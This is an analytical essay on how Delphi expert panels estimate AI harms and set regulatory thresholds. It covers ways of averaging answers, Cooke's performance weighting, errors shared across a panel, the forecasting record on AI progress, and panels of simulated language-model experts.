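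Researchers following either of two recent checklists should describe their procedures in full. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, by Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, covers all the consensus methods used in biomedical research. DELPHISTAR, introduced in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, is specifically for Delphi studies. Both were developed using Delphi panels. DELPHISTAR's organisers invited 1,072 experts, of whom 91 completed the first round, and kept the items that at least 75% of respondents scored 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale.

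*Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* checked 86 studies of ear, nose and throat medicine against the DELPHISTAR reporting checklist and found that only three reported their methods with good completeness. Many of the studies probably predate the checklist, so this doesn't show that researchers ignore it. Better reporting can reveal a weak consensus rule but can't correct it. A panel of ten with a 70% cut-off could describe every step perfectly and still reach consensus by chance.

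AI panels could also publish every expert's final answer, without names, as SaferAI did for its pilot. Readers could then apply any consensus rule they like.

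## Combining the answers into one number

A panel usually has to supply a single figure, even if it publishes every expert's answer, because a regulator with a 1% limit needs one number to compare with that limit. A facilitator can average the same answers in several ways, and the choice of method can determine whether a developer has to add safeguards.

Suppose 12 experts estimate the yearly risk that an AI model will cause some serious harm. Their answers, in percent, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. A regulator requires safeguards if the risk is above 1%.

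### Four kinds of average

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, here 1.98%. The median is the midpoint of the two middle answers, here 0.75%. For the geometric mean, the facilitator multiplies the 12 answers together and takes the twelfth root, which gives 0.77%. This amounts to averaging the logarithms, so an answer ten times too high and another ten times too low cancel out. A performance-weighted mean gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions, and could fall anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, depending on who those experts are.

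The developer therefore has to add safeguards if the regulator goes by the mean, but not if it goes by the median or the geometric mean. The averages differ mainly in how they treat answers far from the rest:

| Average | Panel's answer | If the 10% answer were 50% | If one 0.1% answer were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.98% | 5.31% | 1.97% |
| Median | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Geometric mean | 0.77% | 0.88% | 0.43% |

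One high answer can raise the mean a lot. Here, the expert who answered 10% accounts for 42% of it. The median doesn't depend on how far that answer is above the others. The geometric mean is affected only weakly by high answers but strongly by very low ones, so a single expert who dismisses the danger can lower it a lot. If anyone answers zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other 11 answer.

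With performance weights, how much a warning counts depends on the test score of the expert who gave it. Suppose the best scorer gets 80% of the weight and the other 11 experts share the rest equally. The panel's answer is 0.82% if the best scorer is one of the experts who said 0.5%, but 2.8% if the best scorer is the expert who said 3%.

There is a good argument for using the mean when the limit concerns expected harm, because if the regulator treats each expert as equally likely to be right, the overall chance of harm is the mean of their estimates. The argument for the median is that very high answers are sometimes mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. The geometric mean suits a panel whose members are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because the ordinary mean would then usually be too high.

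For rare and severe harms, the mean seems the better default, provided the facilitator first asks the outliers for their reasons. **A few answers usually lie far above the rest for such harms, so a regulator that switches from the mean to the median or geometric mean will tend to require safeguards later.**

### The same panel after revision and dropouts

The experts now see the median, and each moves halfway towards it, as in the revision formula given earlier. Then two experts leave, and the facilitator drops their answers.

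| Stage | Range | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Experts above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 0.1–10% | 1.98% | 0.75% | 0.77% | 4 of 12 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 0.4–5.4% | 1.36% | 0.75% | 0.95% | 4 of 12 |
| Then the two highest leave | 0.4–1.9% | 0.81% | 0.63% | 0.71% | 2 of 10 |
| Or the two lowest leave | 0.5–5.4% | 1.55% | 0.88% | 1.12% | 4 of 10 |

If the two experts with the highest answers leave, the mean falls from almost twice the limit to below it, and the panel's highest answer drops from 100 times its lowest to only about four times. If the two with the lowest answers leave instead, the mean stays above the limit and the developer has to add safeguards.

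When everyone moves towards the median, the geometric mean rises and the ordinary mean falls. The geometric mean depends on ratios, and moving from 0.1% to 0.4% is a fourfold increase, while moving from 10% to 5.4% is less than a halving. The median stays below 1% throughout, which makes it hard to distort, but it would have stayed there even if the expert who said 10% had been right.

### Multiplying the estimates

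The more factors a risk model multiplies together, the more errors in the same direction can distort the result. If a panel sets each of ten factors 20% too low, their product is about 11% of the true value (0.8^10). A true harm of $500 million a year would then appear to be about $54 million, well under a $100 million limit.

Errors in different directions distort the product much less. If each factor were equally likely to be 20% too low or 25% too high, independently of the others, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about two, compared with the ninefold error that arises only when the experts are too low on every factor.

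SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors of this kind. Two are counts (the number of criminal groups and how many attacks each attempts per year), six are the chances of getting through the steps of an attack, and two are amounts of money (the ransom and the victim's recovery costs). Because the ransom and recovery costs are added together, underestimating every factor by 20% would give about 13% of the true total, rather than the 11% that would result from multiplying all ten.

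Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, give figures for two of the quantities on which this panel disagreed so widely:

| Quantity | Without AI | Most capable model, mean in round 1 | Most capable model, median in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 52 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 524 | 400 |

Multiplying the first-round means gives about 27,000 attempts a year, compared with 12,000 from the second-round medians and 2,000 without AI. An analyst who used the medians would therefore report less than half as much harm, before accounting for whether the attacks succeed. The experts revised their answers between rounds, so the choice between means and medians probably explains only part of the gap.

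The experts agree more closely on probabilities, but small differences can still change the result substantially because the model multiplies six probabilities together. Without AI, these range from 30% to 80%, and the chance of completing all six steps is about 3.3%. If one expert's estimate for every step is 1.1 times a colleague's, that expert's overall probability will be 77% higher.

Analysts also have to decide whether to average the experts' answers before or after multiplying them. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success each, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% chance. Averaging each factor first gives 55 attacks at 30%, or 16.5 successes. Multiplying first gives one success for the first expert and 50 for the second, an average of 25.5. When the same people give high answers to every question, averaging each factor first hides how bad things would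 be if they were right.

Murray and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation. For each draw, they pick one expert at random and take all ten factors from that person's answers, which keeps each expert's related estimates together. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so all have equal weight.

The resulting totals for the human panel were very lopsided. Murray and colleagues report that the mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values. As with the invented panel, a regulator using the median would see a smaller risk than one using the mean.

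Even the mean may be too low. The researchers asked experts how unsure they were about the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to account for rare disasters when they estimate an average. If 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.1 million. An expert who pictures a typical attack will say $100,000, about an eleventh of that. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

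### Cooke's method of weighting experts

Equal weights make sense if nobody knows which experts are better at estimating. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a way to find out by testing them. Researchers have applied his method, also called the Classical Model, to volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and rising sea levels. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes how it works:

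1. The analyst writes a set of test questions, known as seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
3. The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each of the four intervals these values create. For a well-calibrated expert, the shares should be about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
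4. The analyst also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero, and the analyst scales the other weights so that they add up to 1.
6. The experts answer the real questions in the same format, and the analyst takes the weighted average of their probability distributions.

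The calibration score in step 3 comes from this statistic:

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of test questions, p is the expected share of answers in an interval, s is the actual share, and Σ means the sum over the four intervals. The analyst converts T into a probability using a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. For the first, the truth falls into the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so T is 0 and the calibration score is 1. The second is overconfident, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, so T is 12.4 and the score is 0.006. To get the same weight, the second expert would need an information score nearly 170 times as high. Calibration therefore affects an expert's weight much more than narrow ranges do, and experts can't gain much by pretending to be precise.

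### Does the weighting help?

Some evidence suggests that the scores measure real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Goossens tested teachers and students at a technical training institution. On technical questions, the teachers scored significantly better than the students on both calibration and information.

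It is harder to show that the weights improve a panel's answer. Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights, equal weights and reliance on the single best expert in 45 studies. They scored each approach by multiplying calibration by information, which is what Cooke's weights reward, and they used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. Both choices favoured performance weights. A fair test would use some questions to set the weights and others to judge them.

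Analysts choose the cut-off in step 5 to give the combined panel the best possible score on the test questions, so an expert whose own score is close to the cut-off can lose all their weight because of one or two answers. If only two experts on a panel of 12 stay above it, the panel loses most of the benefit of consulting a larger group.

Performance weights don't always change the result much. In a study of melting ice sheets that used Cooke's method, Lorenz and Fritz found that the published performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to the equal-weighted median, at about 120 millimetres of sea-level rise.

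Short tests are a serious weakness. The overconfident expert above scored 0.006 on 20 questions, but would score about 0.10 with the same proportions on ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions can't establish whether experts are calibrated. By their calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any busy virologist would make.

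*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) gives some idea of how much the number of test questions matters. It used Cooke's weights to combine the answers of a group of language models. With five test questions per subject, the group got 85.85% of exam questions right, slightly less than the 86.52% from a rival weighting scheme. With 50 questions, Cooke's weights reached 87.42% and the rival 86.78%. The differences are small, and exam questions have known answers, unlike questions about AI catastrophes.

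Even a long test can contain less information than it seems to. Suppose 20 questions ask about cybercrime in 20 countries in the same year, and a police operation breaks up the largest gang. Every expert's forecasts will be too high for most of the countries. The calibration score assumes the questions are independent, so these errors count as separate mistakes even though they have the same cause. In Calleo's simulations of such cases, a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the exact numbers depend on how the analyst models the links between questions.

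Critics also object that experts can raise their calibration score by giving answers they don't believe. With 20 questions, an expert could give absurdly wide ranges for 18 and deliberately miss on the other two. The information score only partly penalizes this.

### Test questions for harms that have never happened

An AI panel can't use past AI catastrophes as test questions, so it would have to ask about something related. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* recommends asking about future events rather than past ones, since experts may already know or half-remember what happened. AI suits this approach because new results arrive within months.

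For a panel on cyberattacks, the facilitator could ask how many ransomware victims criminals will publicly name next quarter, what share will pay, or how many tasks on an unpublished hacking test the next model will solve. A panel on biological attacks could predict the results of an unfinished laboratory trial, such as how many beginners will complete a procedure with a model's help. These questions test whether experts understand the steps of an attack and know how far to trust their own estimates, but not whether they can judge how often terrorists would attempt an attack if it became easier.

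Lorenz and Fritz's experiments with simulated experts show how wide that gap can be. They built one panel from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and another from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and tested both by having them predict various AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Both did well, with average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The researchers then gave both panels the questions from the ransomware study. The GPT-5.1 panel's median estimate of the number of criminal groups with access to the most capable model was 27, and the Claude panel's was 175.

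Weights based on the benchmark questions would have been about equal for the two panels, although one panel expected more than six times as many attackers as the other. The human experts' median was 30, but that doesn't settle who was right. People might differ from language models here, but an expert can also be good at predicting test scores without knowing how criminals will respond.

Questions about AI progress are also likely to depend on one another. If the next generation of models is stronger than expected, an expert who expected slow progress will be wrong on nearly every question. Adding questions therefore helps less than it would if they were independent. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

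AI panels should probably use test questions to find experts whose ranges are far too narrow, give those experts less weight, and weight the rest equally. SaferAI already gives its experts calibration exercises as training. If it scored the exercises, it could warn overconfident experts before they answered the real questions, which might help more than giving them less weight afterwards.

### Publishing the whole distribution

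An average can hide problems that are obvious in the individual answers. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a figure only a third as high as the supplied no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Both may have had reasons, but a reader who saw only the panel's average wouldn't know to ask for them.

Lorenz and Fritz found a clearer case when they reran the study with simulated experts. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. They wanted estimates of the amount paid, but four of the five experts on the Claude panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. This counted the 30% twice, because the risk model already had a separate step for whether the victim pays. For the weakest AI model, the five answers were $170,000, $170,000, $175,000, $180,000 and $575,000.

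The mean of these answers is $254,000, the geometric mean about $221,000 and the median $175,000. All are less than half the intended baseline, so none of them would have fixed the problem. After seeing a summary of the answers, the one expert who had read the question correctly lowered that answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side". When the researchers reworded the question, all five experts' first answers were within 6% of $550,000. Anyone looking at the original five answers could have guessed that the experts had read the question in two different ways.

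Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, rather than the expected harm. A regulator might reasonably treat a guaranteed loss of $100 million a year differently from a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion, even though the expected loss is the same.

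Readers need to know what a published distribution describes. SaferAI's simulations show the experts' uncertainty about average yearly harm, but not how much harm varies from year to year. A 10% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion is therefore different from a 10% chance of a billion-dollar loss next year. For example, if one $5 billion attack happened per decade, harm would average $500 million a year. The chance that the average exceeds $1 billion could then be close to zero, even though the chance of a loss that large next year would be about 10%.

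The main objection to relying on a distribution is that a rule needs one number. A developer who wants to release a model could cite the median of 0.75%, while a campaigner could cite the mean of 1.98% from the same panel. A regulator that chooses between them after seeing the answers is in effect deciding the case without a rule.

But a regulator can publish the whole distribution and still announce in advance which figure will trigger safeguards. Instead of using an average, the rule could require safeguards if more than a quarter of the experts put the risk above 1%. Four of the 12 invented experts did so both before and after they moved towards the median, so the developer would have to add safeguards in both cases. If the two with the highest estimates then left, only two of the remaining ten would be above 1%, and the rule would no longer require safeguards unless the facilitator kept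 the leavers' last answers.

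## Accuracy, and errors the whole panel shares

A Delphi panel can produce a wrong number even when the facilitator words the questions well, keeps every expert to the end and averages the answers sensibly, because all the experts may make the same mistake. A shared mistake won't show up as disagreement in their answers, so it can be found only by comparing the panel's estimate with the truth. Researchers have done that mostly with trivia questions and old technology forecasts.

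### Delphi against simpler methods

The simplest alternative to Delphi is a statistical group, where the facilitator asks each expert once, in private, and averages the answers. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies comparing the two and found Delphi more accurate in 12, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, report that an earlier review by Woudenberg (1991) also found Delphi slightly more accurate than meetings.

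*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) breaks down the score of 12 to two study by study, and the evidence for Delphi is weaker than the score suggests. Only five of the 12 studies that favoured Delphi found a significant improvement, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. Another five found Delphi better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance. The last two found it better only under certain conditions. In one of them, extra rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not forecasts of whether it would happen, which matter most to a regulator concerned about a catastrophe.

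The evidence that Delphi is more accurate than meetings is weaker. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would still win at least five of six decided comparisons about 11% of the time. Graefe and Armstrong dropped two studies that had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, which left Delphi ahead three to one. Luck alone would produce a score at least that good 31% of the time.

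They also ran their own experiment with 227 students in 44 small groups. Each group used one of four methods to answer ten questions about percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. In a nominal group, people write down their estimates, talk face to face and then privately give final ones, much as in the IDEA protocol. In a prediction market, people trade shares whose payout equals the correct answer, so the last price serves as the group's estimate.

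| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Compared with averaging the members' first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Significantly better |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | No significant difference |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | No significant difference |
| Meeting | 7.21 | Not tested |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but each method had only 11 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of about a point. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* similarly reports that markets and Delphi did equally well in a field experiment on long-term forecasts.

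Students in the Delphi groups perceived the most disagreement among their members but had the most confidence in their answers. Those in meetings trusted their results least, even though they found their groups cooperative. A regulator can therefore learn little about whether to believe a panel's number from how satisfied the panel was with its discussion.

I think a Delphi panel is probably a little more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. This gain is useful, but small compared with the gaps between AI panels described earlier.

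### Almanac questions and student panels

Most of these experiments used almanac questions, which ask for facts that anyone could look up but few people know. Rowe and Wright give the diameter of Jupiter as an example. A student with no idea of the answer will sensibly move towards the group's average, but the other students have no idea either, so the last round's answers may be no more accurate than the first round's.

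Panels do better when they know the subject. Jolson and Rossow (1971), one of the studies in the review, put almanac questions to panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on the others. An AI panel usually has to answer questions both inside and outside its field. The cybersecurity experts on SaferAI's ransomware panel had to estimate how often each step of an attack works, which many of them deal with professionally. They also had to estimate how many criminal groups would exist if models improved, which is closer to economics or criminology.

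Delphi's accuracy may also differ between forecasts and factual questions. Brockhoff (1975) seemed to find that Delphi was more accurate than meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although the forecasts may simply have been harder. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are better at judging present conditions than at predicting change. If that holds for AI, a panel's estimates for today's models deserve more trust than its estimates for the future models that a threshold is meant to catch.

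Other features of the laboratory experiments probably make Delphi look worse than it is. Many experiments showed people only a median or mean, without the reasoning behind it. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, accuracy improved most among people who saw the others' reasons but no averages. The students in Graefe and Armstrong's meetings had no boss in the room, so their meetings were likely better than most. A well-run panel of real experts might therefore beat a real committee by more than these experiments suggest, but experiments that use almanac questions can't show whether it would.

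### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

Averaging helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If one expert guesses too high and another too low, the average lands between them. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the experts make.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the errors of any two experts. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same one. If σ² is the variance of a single expert's error, the variance of the error in the average of n experts is:

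variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term in the brackets is the experts' individual error, which shrinks as the panel grows. The first is the shared error, and it stays the same whatever n is. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of fully independent experts who would be just as accurate, n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ):

| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
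| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With ρ at 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and the 272 in the study by Saeri and colleagues would be equivalent to about 3.3. If one expert's typical error is 10 percentage points, the average of ten will typically be off by 6.1 points and the average of 272 by 5.5. If the errors were independent, the average of 272 would typically be off by only 0.6 points.

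The 0.3 is an illustration. Measuring ρ properly would require a long list of questions that the same experts had answered and whose correct answers were later known, and no such list exists for AI harms. But ρ is unlikely to be close to zero, because AI experts read the same papers, try the same models and follow the same arguments online. Panelists also get the same briefing and baseline, and after the first round they all read the same summary.

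Experiments on panel size are at least consistent with this. Rowe and Wright describe one that found no clear difference in accuracy between Delphi groups of five, seven, nine and 11 people, and another that found none between groups of three, seven and 11. They recommend panels of five to 20.

The published margin of error doesn't reflect an error the whole panel shares. For the 21.5% average that Saeri and colleagues report for dangerous AI capabilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It would be just as narrow if all such experts exaggerated the danger, or all missed it. **A larger panel narrows the published interval without reducing the error its members share.** Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their averages "summarize expert belief rather than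 calibrated real-world frequencies", but a reader who sees only the interval could easily mistake it for a range of real-world frequencies.

Recruiting different kinds of people helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. Suppose five experts come from each of two fields, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each field and none between fields. Together they are as informative as about 4.5 independent experts, compared with 2.7 if all ten came from one field. People from two fields will share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still be larger than the gain from adding 262 experts from the same field.

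### Technology forecasts checked decades later

Some Delphi forecasts are now old enough to check. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described one of the first large ones, in which 82 experts considered subjects from medicine and space bases to artificial intelligence and weather control. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of their predictions came true, including the use of artificial organs.

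Even if many predictions came true, a reader would need to know how many failed and how far off the dates were to judge their accuracy. Someone who expected a working artificial organ by 1980 and saw one in 2010 was right about the invention but 30 years off on the timing. A historian of technology may count that as a success, but the error would have badly misled a regulator deciding when to have safeguards ready.

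A later analysis by RAND itself judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Decades on, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) could cite only one study of the method's long-term accuracy. It recommends that AI developers consider Delphi for important decisions but advises against taking the results at face value.

Other long-range technology forecasts give some idea of how accurate these panels might be. A report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes earlier analyses of such forecasts for the US defence department. Those analyses found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and that forecasts based on quantitative information did better than the rest.

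Coefficient Giving has also published a check of 100 innovations that the futurists Kahn and Wiener listed in the 1960s as ones that might arrive by 2000. Only about 45% arrived in time. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. If they meant that they expected that many of the innovations to arrive by 2000, they were far too confident.

Kahn and Wiener expected too much of technology, but recent AI forecasters have mostly expected too little, so nobody can use the older record to correct an AI panel's forecasts.

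### The record on AI

In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among AI experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both medians were too late, even though the two groups' forecasts about extinction were far apart.

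In a 2025 survey about biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked specialists what would happen if a language model matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to take until at least 2030. When researchers ran the test, an existing model had already reached that level.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and titled his conclusion "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most people, but even he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had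 reached 94% by September.

The people with the clearest financial interest in a release seem to have had the most accurate sense of how fast the models would improve, so a facilitator who keeps them off the panel to avoid biased judgments of harm may get worse forecasts of capability.

Progress on mathematics, coding and virology tests came largely from the same improvements in the same few models, so one misjudgment about those models would have thrown off the forecasts for all three kinds of test. The dozens of misses are therefore closer to a handful of independent observations. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they will underestimate it in the next, especially if they have now read Todd and adjusted.

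### Errors about pace and errors about harm

A panel that is wrong about how fast AI improves may still be right about how dangerous a given ability would be. Whether the mistake about speed distorts the danger estimate depends on how the facilitator asked the question.

SaferAI asked its experts to suppose that a model could solve a particular task and then estimate what attackers would do with it. An expert who thought such a model was ten years away could answer just as well as one who expected it next month. Saeri and colleagues instead asked for the chance of each level of harm by 2030, so their experts had to combine a forecast of how AI will develop with a judgment about what it would do.

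Here is an example with invented numbers. A panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous ability will arrive within five years. If it does, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and if it doesn't, at 2%. Their overall estimate is:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

If testers then find that a current model already has the ability, the estimate should be 20% by the experts' own reasoning. That is almost three times the published figure, although nobody has changed their mind about the harm. A regulator with a 10% limit who relied on the published figure would have done nothing.

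The biological survey is a real example of this. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. A model had already done so, so the 0.3% figure was a fifth of what the specialists would have estimated had they known. The survey was still useful because the institute had asked for both estimates. If it had asked only for the overall risk, nobody could have corrected the error.

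The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If the panel in the invented example was wrong about the date and also much too pessimistic about the harm, so that the true chance with the ability was 7%, its published 7.4% would look very accurate. Correcting only the date would then raise the estimate to 20% and make it less accurate.

Errors about the pace of AI progress are fairly easy to catch because new test results arrive every few months, but errors about harm are much harder to catch. The accuracy record for AI so far is almost entirely about pace, and it doesn't show whether the same experts overestimate or underestimate what criminals and terrorists would do with better models. If experts predicted new capabilities too late, it doesn't follow that they also underestimate harm. They might also be slow to expect the defences that develop in response.

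### How a slow panel leaves thresholds out of date

Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, plus time for analysis and writing. Saeri and colleagues collected their last answers in November 2025 and published in June 2026.

SaferAI's ransomware study shows how much can change in that time. Murray and colleagues calculated the risk from two kinds of model: the best systems of autumn 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of the Cybench hacking tasks, and a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest tasks in the study. Anterola and colleagues put the best Cybench score at about 93% the following July. By then, seven months after the study was published, the model it labeled "state of the art" was out of date, and current models were close to the hypothetical one on Cybench.

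If a panel correctly finds that safeguards are necessary at capability level 3, that remains true whether models reach level 3 in 2027 or 2030. But a wrong forecast of the date can disrupt plans based on it. A company that expects level 3 in 2030 may schedule its security work for 2029 and have nothing ready if a model reaches level 3 in 2027. It then has to hold back the model or release it without the safeguards, and it will be tempted to release it.

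When a panel is slow, models can also surpass the highest level of ability that its experts considered. A regulator assessing a model above the top of a five-level scale has to extrapolate from the estimates for the highest levels, which were already the least certain. Estimates within the scale can also become outdated as attackers learn to use the models and defenders buy better tools. The success rates that the panel estimated for level 3 may be too low or too high two years later, and there is no reason to expect this error to go mainly in one direction.

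Facilitators can reduce the damage by asking about levels well beyond any current model, and by asking when a model will reach a level separately from what should happen once it does. The regulator could also decide in advance what will trigger a new round of questions, such as a model passing the second-highest level on the scale. This makes more sense than waiting for a fixed review date, because a single release can overtake several years of forecasts.

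### Panels of simulated experts

Language models can answer the same questionnaires in minutes. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study with five simulated experts on GPT-5.1, both rounds took 11 minutes and cost about $11. The human version needed weeks or months of work from each expert. If simulated panels were reliable, a regulator could update its estimates every time a company released a model.

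Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels predicted hidden benchmark scores to within about five percentage points on average. The panels could see other AI systems' scores, but averaging those would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. Memory doesn't seem to explain the panels' accuracy, because on the one benchmark old enough for the models to have seen, they did much worse when they had to recall the scores without any context. The panels also used knowledge about the systems, since their estimates on two of the three benchmarks became useless when the researchers hid the systems' names.

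This is impressive, but filling a gap in a table is easier than extrapolating beyond it, and thresholds depend on extrapolation. On one of the benchmarks, the panels' estimates were least accurate for a system that outscored every other system they had been shown. The same weakness appeared when Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study of melting ice sheets. For 2300 under high warming, the medians from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of 2.6.

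The simulated experts were also overconfident. Each gave a lowest and a highest plausible value for the hidden scores, but the true score fell inside that range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Shared error is an even bigger problem for panels of simulated experts than for human ones. Giving the simulated experts different careers, such as malware analyst or intelligence officer, adds little variety. In the rerun of the ransomware study, experts with different careers on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, and by 0.5 points after feedback. Experts with the same career on two different models differed by 4.8 points, and feedback barely reduced the gap. Five simulated experts on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five would be equivalent to 1.1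 independent experts.

Discussion between models can help correct mistakes that individual models make. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three language models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Their ratings after deliberation were closer to the human reviewers' verdicts than the average of their separate ratings was. But this comparison would count any mistake the models shared with the reviewers as a correct answer.

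SaferAI's language-model estimators gave quantities up to 70% lower than the human experts did. If their estimates of the number of attackers and of attempts per attacker were both 70% too low, the estimated number of attacks would be less than a tenth of the real one. The estimators also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable model, which makes no sense if that model can do everything the weaker one can. The human experts were more consistent, though Murray and colleagues suspect this is partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once.

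In two of the nine risk models, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI systems of 2025 made attacks less harmful than no AI at all. Part of the reason was a belief that clumsy tools would slow skilled attackers down, which is at least possible. The other part was an accident of the ranges. SaferAI fits a curve to each estimate of a quantity, and the mean of that curve is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

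Suppose the baseline for the damage from an attack ranges from $0.5 million to $20 million, with a most likely value of $1 million and a mean of about $4.1 million. A simulated expert gives the same most likely value but a narrower range, from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, which lowers the mean to $1 million. The expected harm falls by three-quarters even though, by the expert's estimate, AI has not changed the typical attack. Thresholds based on such answers would be too high, so safeguards would come late.

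Analysts can't fix this by scaling up every simulated estimate, because Lorenz and Fritz's Claude panel gave a far higher estimate of the number of criminal groups than the human panel did. Whether simulated estimates are too low or too high seems to depend on which model plays the experts, so a facilitator should run several models and treat the gap between their estimates as the minimum uncertainty.

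Simulated panels are more useful for showing when an old estimate should be revisited. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations from after 2018 to the briefing for the ice-sheet study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. A regulator could do the same with each new set of AI test results, keeping the model and questions fixed, and reconvene the human experts if the answers changed by more than a preset amount.

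## Expert panels and the question of how much risk is acceptable

A regulator that requires safeguards once AI adds more than $100 million of harm a year has answered two questions: how much harm a model would add, and how much added harm people should have to bear. The first is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer. Studying attacks and models can't settle the second, because it depends on how much weight to give to safety, cost, fairness and the benefits of the technology.

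Panels often answer both questions at once. Suppose a facilitator asks four experts whether safeguards should start at level 3 in the extortion example:

| Expert | Estimate of added harm at level 3 | Most added harm the expert would accept | Safeguards at level 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150m | $100m | Yes |
| B | $60m | $50m | Yes |
| C | $150m | $200m | No |
| D | $60m | $100m | No |

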